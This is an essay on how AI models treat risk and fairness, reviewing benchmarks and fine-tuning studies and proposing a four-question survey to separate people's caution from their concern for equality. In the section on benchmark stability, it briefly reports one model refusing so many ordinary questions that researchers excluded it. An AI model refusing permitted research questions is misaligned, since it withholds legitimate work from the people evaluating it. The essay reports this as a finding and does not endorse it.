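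An experiment shows that written principles can change a model's attitude to risk, though not always precisely. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models to prefer a modest reward for cooperating with people to a risky attempt to gain much more. Their constitution described an agent that is risk-averse about "the resources under my control" and gave a formula for how risk-averse it should be. Under the formula, the agent should prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. The researchers trained four open models to answer as they would if the constitution were always in their context.

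The trained models became substantially more risk-averse, though their training contained no two-option menus with numerical odds. In Google's two Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to lives saved and another person's money. The researchers treat this as limited generalization. But the sentence about resources covers only the agent's own, so being less cautious with other people's lives and money might be a reasonable reading of it. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

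### How trained models treat risk

In the broadest recent test, many newer models chose the option with the highest average payoff. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 but not when it is 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which is as close to risk-neutral as whole tokens allow. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

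Some models became more cautious when the tokens were for a person:

| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a human | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Three other models showed no meaningful difference. Only one party receives the tokens, so a dislike of inequality can't explain the extra caution. The models had instructions to estimate what the human would want, and a model may have learned that most people are cautious. It may also apply a stricter standard when it gambles for someone else, as Buchak thinks people should.

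One of Claude Opus 5's answers sounds much like Buchak's reasoning. Asked to choose between a steady fund and a riskier one for teachers' pensions, it acknowledged that the riskier fund had a higher average return but rejected the gamble "on behalf of beneficiaries who did not consent to it". Such explanations are weak evidence, since Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how the model reached its choice. The explanations people wrote after the harvesting game had the same problem.

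A model that looks risk-neutral in one test may not be in another. When the average payoff of a gamble over money rose from 10 dollars to 10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being neutral to giving up about 8% of the average to avoid the risk, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to 24%. Opus 5's answers also varied with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of four leading models, but its figures show the opposite. The researchers left its successor, Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused one question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did, so its refusals are hard to interpret as an attitude to risk.

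Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, but their study may have measured a different way of deciding rather than a preference that contradicts the trend towards neutrality. Their task was to choose between investments, and the question that made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious in the other study was also about money, in that case a pension. Buchanan and Foster also required an immediate one-letter answer, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier models were more cautious when they answered without reasoning first.

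Neither result isolates the model's attitude to risk. A model may prefer a sure sum because it dislikes uncertainty or because it assumes that extra money does a rich person less good. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate these two explanations.

### How trained models share

There is less evidence about fairness. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemma in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. On Fehr and Schmidt's scale, Gemma's estimates were 0.454 for α, the dislike of being behind, and 0.542 for β, the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, which is the opposite of Gemma's result.

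These estimates may be unreliable, because Gemma accepted any positive offer, while Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that a player with an α of 0.454 should reject anything below about 24% of the money. If the estimates were right and Gemma were neutral to risk, it would behave almost exactly like someone following maximin behind a two-person veil, because α + β is 0.996. Testing that prediction would be useful, since a choice in the ultimatum game involves no lottery over who gets which share.

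A model might also divide money equally because people expect it to, whether or not it would give up anything for equality in other settings. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged how a language model should divide money on someone's behalf. Their average rating was highest for giving away 5 units (about 0.78) and lowest for giving nothing (−0.75). If raters apply this norm when they compare a model's answers, the reward model will score equal splits higher, even if the same raters would keep more for themselves.

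The games Abels and colleagues used are harder to interpret in one respect, because a model's move also depends on its predictions of what others will do. A contribution to a common fund may reflect concern for the other players, an expectation that they will contribute in return, or a misunderstanding of the game. The researchers gave the models 24 personas to test whether the estimates followed the instructions. The broad priorities usually did, but the weights on inequality and the other goals varied between models and games. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction to value equality will be equally effective in every model and setting.

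### Does ethical training make models cautious?

Training a model to be ethical could also make it avoid financial risk, even if none of the training examples involves a gamble. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, fine-tuned five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers and then tested their attitudes to risk. One example was a request for help making a bomb, and the good answer was a refusal.

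In one test, a model chose how much of $10 to invest in a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor would invest all $10. Mistral, a small open model with little previous safety training, invested $5.65 before the fine-tuning and $1.05 afterwards. When told to love risk, the fine-tuned model invested nothing. Training on only the helpful or only the honest examples also increased caution, although those examples did not contain the word "risk".

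Across the five models, a 10% increase in the score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect of ethics on risk attitudes. The fine-tuning clearly changed Mistral's choices, but it is less certain that the effect holds for models in general. GPT-4o, which already gave ethical answers more than 90% of the time, barely changed, so the estimate relies heavily on models with more room to improve. Running each test hundreds of times makes each model's average more precise, but the estimate still comes from only five models.

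Mistral may also have become more pessimistic or noncommittal in general, rather than more averse to risk. Its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest the drop may have contributed to pessimism. Its average forecast of future investment, based on company reports and scored from −1 to 1, fell from 0.124 to 0.001. "No change" and "no information" both counted as 0, so more noncommittal answers could have lowered the average. Fine-tuning the same model on a similar amount of unrelated text would help show how much of the change came from the ethical content. The experiment trained Mistral on example answers rather than with a reward model, so it doesn't show whether learning from people's comparisons has the same effect.

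Other evidence suggests a smaller effect or none. Wang and colleagues gave a financial risk questionnaire to two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Llama's risk tolerance fell from 27.76 to 25.64 and Qwen's from 26.92 to 22.72, but all four scores were in the questionnaire's average range. The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested have presumably had plenty of safety training, yet most of them, though not Opus 5, are closer to neutral than their predecessors. The benchmark doesn't identify which part of training produced this trend, so safety training may have made models more cautious while something else, such as training in mathematics, made them less so.

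Some researchers deliberately add a different kind of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that focus training on a model's lowest-scoring answers instead of its average score, which can reduce rare but harmful answers. But the caution applies to the reward model's score, so its effect depends on what a low score means. If the reward model is trained as though people's fear of personal loss were a moral principle, these methods will make the system especially careful to avoid personal losses, including ones that people like Tom would gladly risk.

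Fine-tuning can also give a model a chosen attitude to money gambles. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices followed them closely. Wang and colleagues found fine-tuning more effective than prompt instructions and suggest setting the target by surveying the people or company the model will serve. The survey has to measure people's attitude to risk separately from their view of fairness, or fine-tuning will closely match the model to the wrong target.

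## How preference data could be collected so that the motives separate

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published AI training data that separate people's caution from their concern for fairness. Researchers have tried most of the steps needed to collect such data, but in separate experiments, most of which did not involve AI. The procedure proposed here combines those steps with some new ones, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

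### Four questions about the same money

Each participant considers two prizes, 12 and 0, in four situations:

- Behind the veil, a coin flip decides whether she or a stranger gets the 12.
- In the matched lottery, she flips the coin alone.
- As a planner with a fixed payment, she knows that the coin will decide which of two strangers gets the 12.
- In a common gamble for others, one coin flip gives both strangers 12 or both of them nothing.

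In each situation, the experimenter offers a guaranteed payment instead, the same for everyone involved, and raises it until the participant accepts. The experimenter keeps the wording as similar as possible across situations and randomizes the order.

Hörisch asked the same people the first two questions, as did Heufer and colleagues. Traub and colleagues had people judge distributions both as future members and as umpires. Clist and colleagues used a common gamble, but the chooser's own money was also at stake. No study seems to have asked the same people all four questions.

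Nadia, a participant, and her answers below are invented. The average prize is 6, and half the difference between the prizes is also 6, so if she considers a guaranteed payment of e as good as the gamble, her coefficient is (6 − e)/6.

| Situation | Who faces the risk | Unequal results? | Equally good certain payment | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched lottery | Nadia | No | 5.40 | 0.1 |
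| Common gamble for others | Two strangers | No | 3.60 | 0.4 |
| Planner's choice | Two strangers | Yes | 2.40 | 0.6 |
| Veil | Nadia and a stranger | Yes | 3.60 | 0.4 |

Nadia hardly minds gambling with her own money but is much more careful with other people's. Each stranger has an even chance of getting 12 in both the common gamble and the planner's choice, so her caution on their behalf should affect both answers equally. Her coefficient is 0.2 higher in the planner's choice, and this difference measures her dislike of unequal results. Subtracting her coefficient in the matched lottery from her coefficient behind the veil would have given 0.3, because that difference includes some of her caution for the stranger.

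The figure of 0.2 may be too low because, as in the Ugandan experiment, only the common gamble puts the pair's total at risk. If Nadia especially dreads both strangers ending up with nothing, the difference between the two answers will shrink.

The experimenter could add a fifth question that tells her which stranger will get the 12, so that nobody faces any risk. Her answer would probably overstate her dislike of unequal results, since it could also reflect a dislike of unequal chances or a belief that money does more good for someone who has none. The two estimates would then give a range.

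### Noisy answers and a test of the model

One set of answers gives little information about one person. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.14, so Nadia's true difference could easily be zero even though the estimate is 0.2. She needs to answer the questions again with other prizes.

A *hierarchical* model also helps, by estimating everyone's motives together and pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. Suppose the average fairness concern is 0.3, and people's true values vary about as much as the errors in measuring them. The model would estimate Nadia's fairness concern at 0.25, halfway between her own figure and the average. As she answered more questions, the estimate would depend more on her answers. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*,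 used such a model to estimate individuals' attitudes to risk and evaluate their insurance purchases. Nobody seems to have extended it to all four situations.

The group average should come from the same questions rather than from earlier research on fairness. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* puts the average dislike of being behind at 0.467 and of being ahead at 0.331. If those figures applied behind the veil, they would add up to a coefficient of about 0.8 even for someone neutral to risk. Yet Frignani and Ponti concluded that risk aversion alone could explain their participants' choices behind the veil. The meta-analysis also found that estimates vary with the task and the participants.

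The calculation also assumes that the motives add, which the experimenter can test with a question kept out of the estimation. Nadia values a shared gamble, in which she and a stranger either both get 12 or both get nothing. Unequal results lowered the value of the strangers' gamble by 1.20, from 3.60 to 2.40. If her motives add, unequal results should also lower the value of a gamble that includes her by 1.20. Since she valued the veil at 3.60, she should value the shared gamble at 4.80.

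If people in Nadia's position typically answer 4.00 instead, inequality matters less to them when their own money is at stake, and the model is wrong. In the closest precedent, Zame and colleagues tested whether people's risky personal choices and riskless social choices fit with their risky social ones. Within each kind of choice, people were generally consistent but often made some errors.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and randomizing their order. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Consistency checks also miss people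 who reliably answer a different question from the one intended, such as a participant who always takes "fair" to mean "what people have earned".

The experimenter should decide at random who sees which questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines what goes wrong when users' own objectives influence the prompts they write. If cautious people mostly asked about savings and egalitarian people mostly asked about sharing, a reward model could fail to separate the person's motive from the topic.

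### Training and testing the system

The developer would then discard the estimates of caution, combine the fairness estimates and use the result in training. This step is new. The developer could generate comparisons from a formula that contains only the fairness concern and train a reward model on them, or could write a principle. With a fairness concern of 0.2, payments of 4.80 each are as good as a division of 12 and 0, so the principle might allow the system to give up a fifth of the total to avoid leaving one of two people with nothing.

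Combining the estimates also involves a moral choice. Averaging the estimates for people who lean towards equality with those for people who lean towards a larger total could produce a principle that few of them hold, so the developer should publish the whole range.

The trained system needs two tests. In the first, it chooses between giving two people 5 each and flipping a coin to decide which of them gets 12 and which gets nothing. In the second, it chooses between giving them 5 each and a gamble in which both get 12 or both get nothing. If it learned only the fairness concern of 0.2, it should choose 5 each in the first test and the gamble in the second. A system that refuses both gambles has probably learned caution as well, and one that accepts both may be maximizing the average.

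Mikaelson and colleagues offer a useful model for such tests. They first measured how AI models chose between bare amounts, then added details such as who would receive the payoff, to see what difference each one made. However, they used only even odds, and they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. The tests should therefore include ordinary requests for advice, with rare disasters as well as coin flips. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) poses the more general question of how to infer from a system's decisions the *social welfare function* it is maximizing, a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one number.

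### What existing methods can learn

The nearest technical work asks the same question about human decision makers. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, assume that a policymaker ranks options by a weighted power mean of people's utilities:

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

The weights w add up to 1 and set how much each person counts, while p sets how much the policymaker favors the worse-off. When p is 1, the formula gives average utility. As p falls, the lowest utilities matter more, and in the limit only the lowest one matters. For example, suppose a policymaker who counts two people equally prefers utilities of 4 and 4 to utilities of 9 and 1. The two options are equally good when p is 0.5, since ((√9 + √1)/2)² = 4. Her p must therefore be below 0.5, and more comparisons would narrow the range further.

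Pardeshi and colleagues proved that a learner can predict such a policymaker's choices from a manageable number of comparisons, even if some contain errors. If the weights are known, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. They also tested an algorithm on realistic utilities for 18 people involved with a US food charity, including donors and volunteers. The decisions were simulated, so the researchers knew the true p. Negative values of p describe the policymakers who care most about the worse-off. Unfortunately, the algorithm estimated p less consistently when it was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, probably because changes in a negative p affect the predicted choices less.

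The method assumes that the utilities are known and that the policymaker is trying to serve everyone. It doesn't separate fairness from caution. With p = 1 − γ, the power mean is the certainty equivalent of a gambler with relative risk aversion γ, so applying the method to choices from behind a veil would give a single number that combines both motives. The method suits planners better, although p would still include their caution on other people's behalf.

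Researchers later studied how many questions each person must answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved that, under their assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility but not to take inequality into account. To see why, suppose half of an assistant's users want short answers and half want formal ones. If the same half wants both, a short, formal style gives those users everything they want and the others nothing. If the two halves are different people, everyone gets one of the two things they want. One anonymous answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but two answers linked to the same person can. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that asking people for the best of three options can also provide enough information.

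These results show how satisfaction varies between people, but not why anyone made a choice. Ge and colleagues call one of their measures "risk-adjusted welfare", although it penalizes inequality between people whose utilities involve no gamble. Still, the results give developers a practical reason to keep each person's answers linked, which Ge and colleagues say preference datasets often fail to do. Without that link, a developer could still subtract one group average from another but would miss people whose motives pull in opposite directions.

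Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning estimates the other motive, risk aversion. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behavior, usually assuming that they are neutral to risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates people's goals and attitudes to risk together, allowing for anything from neutrality to concern with only the worst case. In a driving game with ten people, this method described their behavior better than a risk-neutral model, especially when they might crash.

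Even this simpler problem doesn't always have a unique answer. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) found that behavior in one environment only partly determines a person's utility curve, and that observing the person in several environments helps. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reached accurate estimates faster by choosing situations likely to be informative. The same approach could shorten Nadia's questionnaire. But *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that some informative situations may be so risky that people refuse to take part.

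These methods treat all of a person's caution as an attitude to risk. If a driver slows down near a school because a child might run out, a model that includes only the consequences for the driver will misclassify the driver's concern for the child as fear of a crash. It could learn that concern only if the researchers had included the child's safety as a possible goal.

Methods for learning *value systems* include several goals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a list of named values and learns what each one means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The method assumes that the weighted values add up. The paper reports tests only in simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through Shanghai.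 In the route simulation, correlations between the values made the agents' weights harder to learn. This problem would be most extreme if the list contained "safety for myself" and "equality" and the choices were made behind an even-chance veil, where the two would always rise and fall together. The method would still need planners and common gambles to separate them.

### Is caution for other people a moral view?

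The procedure discards all caution, some of which may be part of people's morality. Buchak thinks we should be especially careful when we take risks for people whose attitudes we don't know, and Nadia's coefficient of 0.4 for the strangers' common gamble may reflect this view. As a planner, she would choose 4 and 4 over 12 and 0. But a system trained only on her fairness concern of 0.2 would value the unequal division at 4.80 and choose it, against her judgement in a case where she had nothing to gain or lose.

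The problem is worse for a prioritarian, who cares about how badly off each person is, not about the gap between people. If two strangers each had an even chance of getting nothing, she would be equally concerned whether they would both lose together or one would lose and the other win. Her two answers would be the same, and the procedure would wrongly record that she had no moral reason to favor the worse-off.

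This objection seems logically right to me, so the developer should discard only caution about the chooser's own payoff.

Training would then use the planner's whole coefficient of 0.6, with its two parts labelled separately. The pair of tests would need a lower certain payment, such as 3 each, because Nadia would choose the common gamble over 3 each but would not choose the unequal division over it.

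Some caution for others may still come from a guess about their tastes or a fear of blame. The experimenter could check by telling Nadia that both strangers would happily take the gamble. If she then stops being cautious, she was probably protecting people who had not agreed to the risk, and an assistant should copy her caution only when it doesn't know what its users want. If she stays cautious, a prioritarian principle is a more likely explanation.

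### Who may correct a person's choice?

A developer who adjusts Nadia's choice to remove the effect of her fear claims to know better than she does what the choice expressed. Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar correction for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, and call it a "bold claim" that a statistician's model of voters' preferences could be more accurate than the voters' own reports.

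A developer who trains on Nadia's uncorrected choice behind the veil is also interpreting it, by assuming that it shows how she thinks other people should be treated. Whether a correction is legitimate depends on what the developer asked her. If she was voting on a rule she would have to live under, her vote should count even if she cast it out of fear. But if the developer asked what would be fair to others, her fear for her own money is irrelevant. The developer should therefore tell participants in advance how it will use their answers, and let them see and reject the principle it infers from them.

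That protects the participants, but most people affected by an AI system will never take part. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that technical design can't settle whose interests count, and that institutions must give affected communities a way to contest a system's objectives. A better estimate of Nadia's motives doesn't give her or the developer authority over those communities.

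### Users' right to their own risks

A person's caution about risk may still matter when an assistant acts for them alone, even if it has no place in a principle for dividing money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people who like a popular restaurant equally and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table. One takes the chance and the other books somewhere duller. Neither is making a mistake, and an assistant that booked for both would have to know how their attitudes to risk differ.

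Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between an assistant that represents its user and one that serves as a tool. In their view, the first should usually copy the user's attitude to risk, while the developer may set or limit the attitude of the second. They also ask whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if she values caution only as a way to get money, but the adviser has wronged her if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk.

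So the developer should store Nadia's attitude to her own risks separately, and an assistant should use it only when she alone bears the consequences. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't copy a reckless owner, because other people share the road.

Lottery questions may not be the best way to build such a profile. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider people's general descriptions of themselves and their track records more reliable, and suggest matching users to a few broad risk types. The matched lottery in the procedure only has to measure how Nadia treats one particular gamble, so that the experimenter can interpret her choice behind the veil, and it needn't predict how she invests.

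### Asking for principles instead

Gabriel proposed having people choose principles for AI, and people can debate written principles openly. These measurements would still be needed, because choosing a principle does not remove people's stake in the result. Participants in DeepMind's harvesting game chose between principles, and fear of getting a poor field could still explain some of their choices.

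Showing people what a principle implies before they commit to it would help separate the motives. After Nadia chooses a rule that favors the worst-off, the developer could ask whether she would still want it for two strangers whose positions she knows, or in a gamble where everyone wins or loses together. If she wanted the rule only as insurance for herself, she would have no reason to defend it in the strangers' case, and the developer could learn this before using the rule in training.
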